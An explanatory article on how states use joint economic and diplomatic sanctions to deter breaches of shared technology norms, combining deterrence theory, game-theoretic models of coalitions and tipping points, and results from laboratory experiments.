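# Joint sanctions against states that break shared technology norms

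## What it means to deter a state with joint sanctions

Joint sanctions are penalties, usually economic or diplomatic, that several states impose together on another state for the same reason. Governments have imposed them in response to invasions, coups and human rights abuses, and to enforce agreements about technology, such as the bans on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) explains that international law has no supreme body with authority to punish breaches, so enforcement is left to governments. States write separate enforcement rules into each treaty on weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and where those rules fall short, other governments must either act or leave the breach unpunished.

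A shared technology norm is a rule on making, spreading or using a technology that a group of states treats as binding on all of them, whether or not a treaty contains it. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bars its members from developing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. A defecting state is one that breaks a shared norm while others keep it. Iraq did this in the 1980s, when it secretly worked towards a nuclear weapon despite having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

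Sanctions are the withdrawal, or threatened withdrawal, of normal trade, finance, technology or diplomatic relations for a political purpose. In *International Economic Sanctions*, Iacoviello (2025) distinguishes them from tariffs, which protect an industry or raise revenue, because sanctions are aimed at the conduct of a foreign government. The state that imposes sanctions is the sender, and the state they are imposed on is the target. Sanctions are coordinated when several senders act together for the same reason, as members of the League of Nations did when they cut Italy off from credit and military goods after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

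Besides financial damage, sanctions can cause stigma, the loss of standing a state suffers when others publicly treat it as a violator. *Between War and Words* (Connolly, 2023) recounts how the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The vote had little effect on Russia's trade, but it put other governments' judgement on record.

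### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means keeping a state from starting something by threatening to punish it, while compellence means making it stop or undo something it has already begun. The economist Thomas Schelling settled on the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, because English had no handy opposite of "deterrence". In his main example, the United States warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba, and the warning failed. Washington then had to get the missiles out, which meant moving first, and President Kennedy sent the navy to turn back Soviet ships.

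Schelling gives several reasons why compellence is harder than deterrence. A state can leave a deterrent threat in place for years with little burden to itself, as long as the threat works. A state that wants to compel usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it must choose one it can bear for that long. For a sender of sanctions, this means losing exports month after month. Compellence also needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off compliance. Finally, the demand must specify how much the target has to undo. A government can easily understand a demand not to test a weapon, but a demand to dismantle a weapons programme leaves open which laboratories, staff and records it covers.

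Leaders may accept considerable economic harm rather than shut down a programme under sanctions, because that would mean publicly giving in. If sanctions deter them from starting one, they can say they never meant to.

Compellence by cutting off supplies sometimes works. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any effort to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew. The conditions were unusually favorable, because the French depended completely on one supplier and the demand was for withdrawal from a clearly defined area. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that American threats of all kinds, including military ones, succeed 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. No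 comparable figure exists for deterrence by sanctions, because records of imposed sanctions leave out the states that a threat kept in line, a distortion called the selection effect.

The line between deterring a breach and stopping one already under way blurs when the breach takes time. If the forbidden act is over in an instant, a failure of deterrence is final. If it takes years, as building a weapons plant does, other states can still hope to stop it early by showing that they meant their threat. Sanctions that come too late to undo a breach may still make it a net loss for the violator, and so influence the next decision by that government or another one watching. A gradual breach also lets the violator use what Schelling calls salami tactics, taking a series of steps that are each too small to provoke a reaction, without ever reaching a point where everyone agrees it has crossed the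 line.

### When breaking the norm pays

Suppose a government is weighing whether to break a norm. Let G be what it expects to gain, C the cost that joint sanctions would inflict on it, and p the chance that those sanctions actually arrive and last. A breach brings in G and costs p × C on average, so defection pays when

G > p × C.

The chance p is the product of the chances of three successive steps. Other states must detect the breach, the senders must then agree to act, and they must then stay united long enough for the sanctions to hurt the target. If, to use invented numbers, these chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, then p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Sanctions that would do the target 10 units of harm would therefore deter only gains below 2.4 units.

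Perfect detection would raise the threshold from 2.4 to 3.0. Raising the chance of agreement from 0.5 to 0.9 instead would raise it to 4.3. Because the factors are multiplied, a given increase raises the threshold most when it is made to the weakest one, which in this example is agreement rather than detection.

Arms-control specialists reached a similar conclusion during the Cold War. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A year later, he wrote that a violator will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). These three responses fit the formula. Discouraging the senders lowers the chance that they agree,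 and absorbing the sanctions lowers C. Circumventing the sanctions weakens any cohesion the senders have, for instance when the target turns to a sanctions buster (a third country that supplies or buys from the target when the senders will not).

Detecting a breach is harder than taking a satellite photograph, because the evidence has to persuade the other states imposing sanctions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many American allies did not believe it. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Agreeing on sanctions is also difficult, partly because a breach may threaten only a few of the states that could punish it.

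Iklé also distinguished penalizing a violator from merely restoring the situation that would have existed without the agreement, which matters for the size of C. Injured states may only restore that situation, for example by building the weapons they had given up. The violator then loses its gain if they react and keeps it if they don't, so its expected return is (1 − p) × G, which is above zero unless p is 1. Iklé put the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter a violation, a penalty has to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

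The formula simplifies in ways that mostly make the senders look stronger than they are. It treats C as fixed, but both sides can reduce it. Senders reduce it to protect themselves. The League left Italy's oil imports alone in 1935 because its members feared a wider war and damage to their own economies, and they eventually gave up enforcement altogether. Targets reduce it by preparing. Mussolini's government pushed for self-sufficiency and asked Italians to donate their gold wedding rings. Connolly finds similar preparations in Nazi Germany, which had a word for blockade resilience, and in Japan in the 1930s. This makes deterrence harder, since a government that takes a threat of sanctions seriously also has a reason to make itself less vulnerable.

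### The other half of the threat

A threat gives the target a choice only if the target can avoid punishment by holding back. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which deters only because the listener also understands that he won't be shot if he stops. The same is true of sanctions. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a target that weighs how likely it is to be punished if it resists and how likely it is to be spared if it complies.

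Let q be the chance that a state suffers the same sanctions even though it keeps the norm. Compliance now has an expected cost of q × C, and a breach pays when G − p × C is better than −q × C, which comes to

G > (p − q) × C.

With p at 0.24 and C at 10, a ten percent suspicion (q = 0.1) cuts the deterrent from 2.4 to 1.4, a loss of more than two fifths. If q rises to equal p, no deterrent remains, however severe the sanctions.

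Pauly disputes the assumption, common in models of bargaining, that q is close to zero. The models assume this because sanctions cost the sender too, so a sender that has got its way has no reason to continue them. Pauly gives reasons why a target may doubt this. Senders usually want several things at once, so a state that gives way on weapons may face the same sanctions over its treatment of its own people. Concessions can reveal past misdeeds that the senders did not know about. When there are several senders, satisfying one may not satisfy the rest. This last reason is especially important for joint sanctions, because a wider coalition raises p and C but also adds governments that might keep punishing the target for reasons of their own.

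Greater power can also both help and hurt deterrence by a single sender. Cebul and colleagues argue that a stronger state makes more believable threats but less believable promises, because it can always make another demand. In the case above where agreement rises to 0.9 and p to 0.43, the deterrent grows to 3.3 if q stays at 0.1. If the same show of strength raises q to 0.3, the deterrent is 1.3, slightly below its starting value.

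In a March 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans answered questions about an invented confrontation with China, which varied at random how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The experiment is a cleaner test than historical cases allow, but members of the public answering a questionnaire are in a different position from a cabinet deciding whether to abandon a weapon.

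Recent technology restrictions give targets some reason to suspect that sanctions will stay in place even if they comply. Iacoviello observes that many current measures look built to last indefinitely, and that few people expect the limits on China's access to advanced chip-making equipment to end, whatever China does. These limits are meant to hold back a competitor, and they may do so. But a government that expects to remain under them anyway will not be deterred by a threat to cut off the same trade, so other states have less left to threaten it with.

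### The instruments and who may use them

Trade sanctions block imports from the target or exports to it, either entirely or for single goods such as oil or arms. Export controls are narrower and deny the target particular technologies, components or technical help. Semiconductors are the usual modern example. Financial sanctions freeze assets, close off capital markets or cut banks out of international payment systems. They can also restrict trade without physically stopping shipments. In 2011 and 2012, the United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil sales largely by blocking payments to its central bank.

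Diplomatic measures run from public condemnation to the expulsion of diplomats. Some treaties also let their members withdraw privileges from a state in breach, which can include its vote in the treaty's governing organ. Such a penalty does the senders little harm, so they may agree on it more readily than on a trade ban, but its C is small unless the target cares about stigma.

Only the UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it take measures short of armed force, which Belgium's foreign ministry describes as ranging from trade embargoes to frozen funds and travel bans for named individuals. Any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto sanctions. In its first 45 years the Council imposed them only twice, on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and on South Africa in 1977. By Connolly's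 count, it has created at least twenty sanctions regimes since the Cold War ended.

Since that period of activity, Council members have often disagreed over sanctions. The United Nations records that sanctions on Mali lapsed in August 2023 because the Council could not agree to renew them, and that in March 2024 a Russian veto ended the mandate of the expert panel that helped to oversee sanctions on North Korea. In 2026 the committees that supervise sanctions were working at a minimal level because Council members could not agree who should chair them, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that the main dispute was over the return of UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, a rule that restores lifted sanctions automatically unless a vote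 stops it. The rule prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but the permanent members must also consent to the committee chairs. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia was withholding agreement in retaliation, with China's implicit support.

When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, but it can only recommend measures. Regional bodies can go further by imposing sanctions on their own members, and the European Union also sanctions outsiders. The African Union used sanctions 20 times against 15 of its members between 2000 and 2022, and the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed sweeping economic measures on Niger after the coup of July 2023. Ad hoc coalitions, such as the G7 countries and their partners who acted against Russia in 2022, need no outside permission and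 face no veto, but their sanctions don't bind other countries, so the target can still trade with the rest of the world.

Single states impose most sanctions. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, counted 596 active sanctions at the end of 2023, excluding those aimed at individuals for corruption or human rights abuses. The United States accounted for 47 percent, the European Union for 11, Britain for 9 and the UN for 6. They credit each joint sanction to its lead sender, so the American share includes some that others joined.

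International law only partly supports acting without the UN. It permits countermeasures, which are steps that a state or group of states takes in response to another state's violation. In 1978 a tribunal upheld the United States' right to take them against France in a dispute over an air services agreement. Dunworth doubts that this permission clearly covers arms-control treaties, especially bans on using particular weapons, where a countermeasure might count as a forbidden reprisal. She expects governments to find even lawful countermeasures hard to defend politically without credible confirmation of the breach.

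## Game theory on when states punish together

A government that cuts off trade with a violator gives up its own country's sales. If the sanctions work and the norm survives, every state that values the norm benefits, including those that kept trading. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride, meaning to enjoy a norm or its enforcement while leaving the cost to others. As a result, states can be unlikely to agree on sanctions, and unlikely to stay united if they do, even when all of them want the violator punished.

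In *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, Walentek treats two states considering sanctions as players in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated. Each state loses by imposing its own sanctions and gains from the other's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state loses 2 by imposing sanctions and gains 5 when the other imposes them. If both act, each ends up with 3. If only one acts, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. If neither acts, both get nothing. Each state is better off by 2 if it stays out, whatever the other does, so neither acts and both miss out on the 3. Real senders of sanctions do gain something from their own sanctions, and one with enough at stake may act alone.

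The temptation to keep trading also grows when others comply with sanctions. If one of two identical exporters leaves a market, the other can sell more at a higher price. In the standard textbook case, where the two compete on quantity and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the remaining exporter's profit increases to 2.25 times its previous level. So a sender that strictly polices its own companies makes sanctions-busting more profitable for companies elsewhere.

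### Climate clubs

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions poses the same problem, because every country benefits from the cuts that others make. Nordhaus (2015) found in *Climate Clubs* that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, whereas small trade penalties can hold a large coalition together. Members of a climate club adopt a common carbon tax and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. A country that stays out avoids the carbon tax but loses exports. If the club works perfectly, every country joins and nobody pays the tariff.

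Withholding trade is a useful sanction because trade runs between pairs of countries, so if one raises a tariff, the other can retaliate directly. A country can't single out a free rider by withholding its contribution to a public good such as a stable climate, because that hurts everyone else too. Making trade depend on contributions to the public good lets countries use trade retaliation to enforce those contributions.

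Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, built a simple model to see when this works. It applies to a technology norm if "contributing" means keeping the norm. There are N identical countries, and each trades with all the others. What a country earns from trade with one partner depends on who charges a tariff:

- a, if it charges a tariff and the partner does not
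- b, if neither charges one
- c, if both do
- d, if only the partner does

These run from best to worst, so a > b > c > d. Each country also chooses whether to contribute to the public good. Each contribution gives every country β, including the one that makes it, and a country that holds back keeps α for itself. The model assumes βN > α > β, so everyone is better off if all contribute than if none do, but each country alone gains α − β by holding back.

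Members of the agreement contribute, trade freely with each other and charge a tariff on outsiders. Outsiders do not contribute. Let k be the number of other countries that have joined. If outsiders may not retaliate, as Nordhaus assumed, the payoffs are

joining: β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1)

staying out: α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk

In each line, the b term is the payoff from free trade with countries on the same side. The a term is what a member earns from outsiders that cannot retaliate, and the d term is what an outsider earns from members that tax its goods.

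The only country to join gains (a − b)(N − 1), because it charges tariffs on all the others without facing any in return. The only country to stay out loses (b − d)(N − 1), because all the others charge tariffs on it. The type of game depends on whether each of these amounts is larger or smaller than the gain from free riding, α − β.

| Game | Lone member's gain, (a − b)(N − 1) | Lone outsider's loss, (b − d)(N − 1) | Who joins |
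|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | smaller than α − β | smaller than α − β | nobody |
| Chicken | larger | smaller | some countries |
| Coordination | smaller | larger | everyone or nobody |
| Cooperation | larger | larger | everyone |

With N = 5, α = 5, β = 2, b = 3, and invented values of a = 4 and d = −1, a country that joins alone gets 18, compared with 17 if nobody joins. A country that stays out alone gets 9, compared with 22 if it joins the rest. Each country does better by joining whatever the others do, so this is the cooperation game, and a club looks easy to start.

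Barrett and Dannenberg object that the promise not to retaliate is not credible. Governments refrain from raising tariffs mainly because they expect the other side to retaliate, and that expectation makes ordinary trade agreements last. A country that has just lost its exports to the club does better by retaliating, whatever it promised earlier. With c = 0, retaliation reduces the lone member's payoff from 18 to 2.

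They add that Nordhaus found the outcomes with a computer algorithm, which shows where countries end up but not whether other outcomes were possible. Full membership looks the same whether a country always benefits from joining or benefits only when enough others join, and that difference matters a lot to a government deciding whether to go first.

### The tipping point

When outsiders can retaliate, trade between a member and an outsider is worth c to both. The payoffs become

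joining: β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1)

staying out: α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck

Members now earn less from outsiders (c instead of a) and outsiders lose less to members (c instead of d), so joining is less attractive. Only two of the four games remain. If α − β is larger than (b − c)(N − 1), the linked game is a prisoners' dilemma, and nobody joins despite the threat of tariffs. If it is smaller, the linked game is a coordination game, in which either everyone joins or nobody does.

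In the coordination game, joining and staying out pay the same when the number of other members is

(N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

This is the tipping point, the number of participants above which a country does better by joining than by staying out. N − 1 is the number of other countries, α − β is the gain from free riding, and b − c is what a country loses on each partner when free trade turns into a trade war. The first term is half the number of other countries, because a member is in a trade war with all the outsiders and an outsider is in one with all the members. The second term raises the tipping point further, and it grows with the gain from free riding and shrinks as trade becomes more valuable.

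With N = 5, α = 5, β = 2, c = 0 and b = 3, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so a state benefits from joining once three others have joined. With b = 1, the tipping point is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so all four others must join first.

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3, joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| b = 3, staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
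| b = 1, joining | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| b = 1, staying out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

With b = 3, a country gets 12 by joining and 15 by staying out when two others have joined. When three others have joined, it gets 17 by joining and 14 by staying out. With b = 1, it still does better by staying out when three others have joined (12 against 11), and joining is better only in the last column (14 against 13).

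Everyone does best if all five join, but that does not mean they will. The tipping point always lies above half the other countries, so a government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out. The costs of being wrong are lopsided too. With b = 3, a country that joins alone ends up with 2 when it could have had 17. (Students who played these games for money found the version with b = 1 much harder to coordinate.)

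The same table shows how a complete coalition can collapse. Suppose all five countries have joined and b = 3. If one leaves, perhaps because it was bribed, the other four each still have three fellow members and prefer to stay. If a second leaves, the remaining three each get 12 by staying and 15 by leaving, so they leave too. With b = 1, a single departure is enough to cause the collapse.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest a treaty that takes effect only when it has as many signatories as the tipping point requires. With b = 3, that means three countries, and once they are bound, the other two gain by joining. The three must be bound because each has only two fellow members and would rather leave. Signatories have no obligations until the treaty takes effect, so a country loses nothing by signing early. The treaty requires less than Nordhaus's promise, because it binds only the countries that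 chose to sign. The agreements on the ozone layer and on oil pollution from ships had a similar design. Under the oil pollution agreement, coastal states had their own reasons to turn non-complying tankers away from their ports, which made the threat easy to believe.

Hagen and Schneider, in *Boon or Bane?*, reached a similar result by combining algebra with numerical simulation. Trade sanctions stabilize a climate coalition and draw in more members if it is above a certain size, but retaliation breaks up smaller coalitions. They therefore think sanctions could help complete a large coalition but not start one. They later concluded that trade sanctions succeed only if both Europe and the United States belong to the coalition, and that the disruption to trade can do substantial harm even when the coalition grows.

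The model does not fully fit sanctions against states that break technology norms. In the model, members both keep the norm and punish those who don't, and the penalty falls on every outsider. Ordinary sanctions penalize only the violator, so a third country can keep the norm and go on trading with the violator without penalty. As the coalition grows, those who stay out mostly gain business. Secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties that keep dealing with the target, are closer to the model, but they also give those third parties a reason to retaliate.

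### What holds a coalition together

A coalition may include one government that sells the target very little and another that depends on it for fuel. Scholars of sanctions disagree about what happens in such coalitions.

Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, argues that joint sanctions are often themselves a product of coercion. A leading state recruits others through persuasion, threats and promises, and they join only if they find it credible. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) argues that a leader gains credibility by choosing sanctions that hurt its own economy or by committing itself through an international institution, because backing down would then embarrass it in front of its own public and other governments. Costlier sanctions should therefore attract more partners, and in 99 cases since 1945 they were associated with more cooperation. That correlation can't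 show which came first. Martin also notes that sanctions may never happen if no state takes the lead, and such cases leave no record.

A leader's threats can fail, as they did in a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. In 1982 the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them join sanctions over martial law in Poland. American companies lobbied Congress against the sanctions, and members introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have backed a trade war, which made the threat hard to believe. On this account, a partner with close ties to the target will join if the leader has enough at stake to pay it off or punish it. The breadth of the coalition then depends more on the leader's resolve than on how much the members agree.

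Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, looks at what happens after partners have joined. The argument builds on the distinction Fearon draws in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* between agreeing on a deal and enforcing it. Joint sanctions could fail at the bargaining stage for two reasons. States may seek partners mainly in bitter disputes, where the target would resist anyway. Or the state leading the sanctions may appeal to a principle to win partners, and then be unable to compromise. When Iraq offered in late 1990 to leave all of Kuwait except two islands, the coalition had to refuse, because any such deal would have broken the rule on sovereignty that held it together. This second problem could easily arise with a technology norm, since there may be no acceptable compromise between keeping a ban and breaking it.

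Drezner tested these explanations on sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and found little support for either. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, and claims of violated sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer. The problem arose at the second stage, which Drezner calls enforcement. Smuggling did not seem to be the main cause, because wider coalitions did more economic damage to the target. At the highest level of cooperation, the damage came to 3.3 percent of national income without the support of an international organisation and 3.7 percent with it. Instead, governments in ad hoc coalitions agreed to take part and later changed their minds, which Drezner calls backsliding.

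The American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is the main example. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their own sales. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980. President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office. As in the table above, once one member leaves, the others have less reason to stay.

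A target that expects a coalition to break up will wait. If a wide coalition could do 10 units of harm but has only a 0.2 chance of lasting, and a narrow one could do 4 units with a 0.9 chance, the expected harm is 2 units from the wide coalition and 3.6 from the narrow one. Drezner concludes that "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". Where interests diverge, this argument leads to a different forecast from Martin's. The reluctant member may join without much pressure and then be the first to leave, so the target can infer little from broad support at the start.

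Drezner thinks international organisations can prevent this by reassuring each member that the others are holding firm. A threat to punish members that leave is empty, because once a country has gone, the rest have little to gain from adding a second set of sanctions against it. Organisations can also pass on compensation, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and make sanctions easier for leaders to defend at home. In 1993 and 1994 Japan was reluctant to act against North Korea without the United Nations, partly because Japanese political parties had embarrassing financial links to a pro-North Korean residents' association. Some organisations are probably better at holding members together than others. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (2014) proposes a theory that small ones such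 as the European Union should secure their members' cooperation far better than the UN does.

This is in some tension with Barrett and Dannenberg, who cite earlier work by Barrett in which getting states to join a treaty is harder than getting members to comply. The two views concern different arrangements. A treaty can set a threshold and bind its signatories before anyone acts, whereas the grain exporters had made only a hasty pledge, which they could drop without legal consequences.

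In spatial models, which represent each government's preferred outcome as a point in space, a coalition's ability to agree depends mainly on how many demands it makes. With one demand, the points lie on a line, and a demand set at the middle member's position can hold because no majority prefers an alternative. With several demands, there is usually no such position. Suppose three sanctioning states want, respectively, weapons inspections, the release of prisoners and access to markets, and the target is willing to give up six units in total. It offers the first two states three units each and the third none. The second and third would prefer a split of zero, four and two. The first and third would prefer two, zero and four to that, and the first and second would then prefer the original offer. A majority always prefers some other package, so the target can keep the coalition arguing for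 as long as it wants.

As Walentek summarizes this school, joint sanctions should work better than single-state ones when there is only one demand. With several demands, they should do so only if an international organisation enforces the sanctions. An organisation can help by writing the demands into a mandate that no member can reopen alone. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, tested three theories of joint sanctions on a newer set of cases and found support for this one. If it is right, a coalition can hold together despite large differences over how hard to press a violator, provided its members all want the same thing from it. A coalition that demands only the closure of a weapons plant should hold together better than one that also demands elections.

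### Reputation, repeated play and retaliation

States that sanction together today will probably need each other again. Consider a prisoners' dilemma in which cooperating costs a state 2 and gives its partner 5. A state that lets its partner down gets 5 once and then nothing, if the partner responds by never cooperating again. If both keep cooperating, each gets 3 per round. Walentek lets w be the chance that they meet again after each round. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w) on average, which is at least 5 if w is 0.4 or more. In general, steady cooperation is worth at least as much as letting the partner down if w is at least the cost divided by the benefit.

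A similar rule applies to states that may never meet again but can learn how others have behaved. Cooperation can survive if the chance of knowing a partner's record is at least the cost divided by the benefit, because a state that abandons one coalition then risks being shunned by the next. Walentek found that joint sanctions were more likely when the leading sender had a record of sticking to earlier ones. They were also more likely when the sender had spent more years in the organisation that coordinates the sanctions, though this seems to hold mostly for senders with weak records.

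Under both rules, a member that faces a higher cost needs a greater chance of future dealings to join in sanctions. If a member depends on the target's fuel and its cost rises from 2 to 4, the chance it needs rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A government's record of joining low-cost sanctions may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when the cost is high.

The threat of retaliation by the target also affects who joins. Mertens notes in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* that 21 percent of sanctions come from senders weaker than the target, and argues that these senders face the highest risk of countersanctions. The backing of an international organisation should reduce that risk by warning the target that other members may join in if it escalates, and by making the original sanctions look legitimate, so that retaliating does the target more political damage. Mertens's statistical analysis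 supports this. However, senders may have to soften their demands and lose time in negotiation to get this backing, and organisations take part in only about a quarter of cases.

Even a partial reduction in retaliation could make a large difference. In the five-country example with b = 3 and the invented values of a and d used earlier, the tipping point is 2.5 if outsiders always retaliate and about 1.6 if they retaliate half the time. At the lower tipping point, a country would gain by joining once two others had joined, instead of three. Nordhaus's club could therefore work without a perfect promise of restraint, but outsiders would have to hold back fairly often.

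Leading senders also choose their partners, which complicates all of these forecasts. *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (Wei 2023) models a leader that weighs the extra pressure a partner would bring against the trouble of working with it. Leaders were less willing to form coalitions with states whose foreign policy preferences differed greatly from their own, and more willing when the partner could add a lot of pressure. The choice is hard when a partner could add a lot of pressure but would also be difficult to work with. When Western governments prepared sanctions on Russia in 2022, they initially exempted Belgian imports of diamonds, French imports of uranium and Italian exports of luxury goods. A leader can keep such partners by letting them leave out the measures that would hurt them most, but the sanctions then do less damage to the target.

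Countries outside the coalition can deter sanctions. Wei also finds that a sender is less likely to impose sanctions when a third state would undermine them for geopolitical reasons or retaliate on other issues. A government with a powerful ally may therefore escape penalties that a more isolated one would face for the same breach.

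## Laboratory experiments on sanctions and cooperation

A coordination game has a good outcome and a bad one, and economists can't predict from theory which one real players will reach, so they have people play for money. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 600 students at two German universities to play the tariff game described above in anonymous groups of five. Each student could hand in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to free ride, although the instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods.

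In the first five rounds, all members of a group received the full value of free trade on top of their earnings from the public good, whatever cards they played. The group then voted on whether to link trade to the public good, so that contributors and free riders would fight a trade war, with the payoffs in the tables above. It played the game it had chosen for five rounds before voting again, for a total of four votes and 25 rounds. Free trade was worth 12 tokens a round in the high-stakes version (b = 3) and 4 in the low-stakes version (b = 1). Students received one euro for every 25 tokens.

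### One vote or a binding majority

Under the unilateral rule, a single vote could impose linkage on the whole group, and everyone could then play either card. This resembles one state starting a trade dispute over a broken norm without knowing who will follow. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed enough votes to reach the tipping point, which was three of five with high stakes and four of five with low stakes. Those who voted for it then had to play red for the next five rounds, while the others could still play either card.

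Twenty groups played each version. With high stakes, 19 of the 20 tried linkage at least once under each rule. Of those 19, 15 coordinated successfully under the unilateral rule, and almost all did well under the multilateral rule. With low stakes, all 20 groups tried linkage under the unilateral rule, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the multilateral rule, three quarters tried it, and they succeeded.

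| Version | Groups linked after first vote | Groups linked after last vote | Red cards in linked groups, last five rounds | Tokens per round in linked groups, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 |
| High stakes, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 |
| Low stakes, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 |
| Low stakes, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 |

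Linkage starts slowly under the multilateral rule but rarely fails once it has started. Under the unilateral rule it starts at once, but the group may end up in a trade war. Linkage can also raise contributions without raising average earnings. With high stakes and the unilateral rule, players in linked groups contributed 85 percent of the time after the first vote, compared with 37 percent in unlinked groups. Both kinds of group averaged 18.9 tokens a round, because the linked groups lost in trade what they gained from the public good.

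Groups also rarely recovered from failed attempts at linkage. In 15 of 18 such cases under the unilateral rule, the group either kept trying and failing or gave up. Groups that hesitated under the multilateral rule often linked later. Over the whole game, players earned more under the multilateral rule when stakes were low and about the same under both rules when stakes were high, because an early but partial attempt was worth about as much as a late, complete one. The worst-off quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule at both stake levels.

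Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version with the majority vote but without the obligation to play red afterwards. It did no better than the unilateral rule. Voting for sanctions therefore seems to have helped little unless players knew that those who had voted yes could not back out for five rounds. This fits the grain embargo of 1980, when exporters made pledges they were free to abandon.

Some players did not vote for linkage under the multilateral rule, although in theory nobody could lose by voting for it. However, a player who expects others to choose cards at random would prefer to vote against it. In the high-stakes version, such a player would expect an average of 21 tokens a round from free riding without linkage, while even a fully cooperating linked group gets only 22. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had never taken part in linkage expected their partners to behave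 the same way with or without it. Those who had taken part expected linkage to change behavior, though they may have learned this by playing.

### Paying to punish

Tariffs in that game came automatically with linkage, so nobody could leave punishment to others. In *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022) made punishment a separate and costly choice. They formed 128 groups of six, each with three students in one city and three in another, who played ten rounds over the internet.

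Each player received 60 tokens a round and could put up to 50 into a common fund. If the fund held 2,100 tokens at the end, everyone kept their savings. If it fell short, the players risked losing 75 percent of their savings, and the risk shrank in proportion to the size of the fund. A fund of 1,470 tokens gave a 70 percent chance of avoiding the loss. A selfish player contributes nothing, because giving up a token when the fund is empty lowers the player's expected savings by a quarter of a token (the part that would have survived the loss), while the reduced risk raises them by only 0.21. The reduced risk raises the combined expected savings of all six players by 1.29 tokens.

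In half of the groups, players could also spend their remaining ten tokens on cutting other members' savings, and everyone saw who had punished whom. Damage rose more than proportionally with the number of tokens spent against the same person, much as sanctions hurt more when more countries join them.

The chance of avoiding the loss was 18 percent lower without punishment than with it. A little punishment was enough to get this result. Players spent 7 percent of the tokens available for punishment and punished nobody in 70 percent of cases. Each token that a player lost to punishment raised that player's contribution in the next round by 0.42 tokens on average. But players in the groups without punishment took home more money, because punishment destroys tokens on both sides and 86 percent of the groups that could punish contributed more than the amount that would have maximized their expected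 earnings.

Punishment rose sharply in the last round, when it could no longer change anyone's behavior, so some players evidently wanted to punish for its own sake. This matters for the free-rider problem among punishers because people who enjoy punishing cheats don't need to be paid or persuaded to do it.

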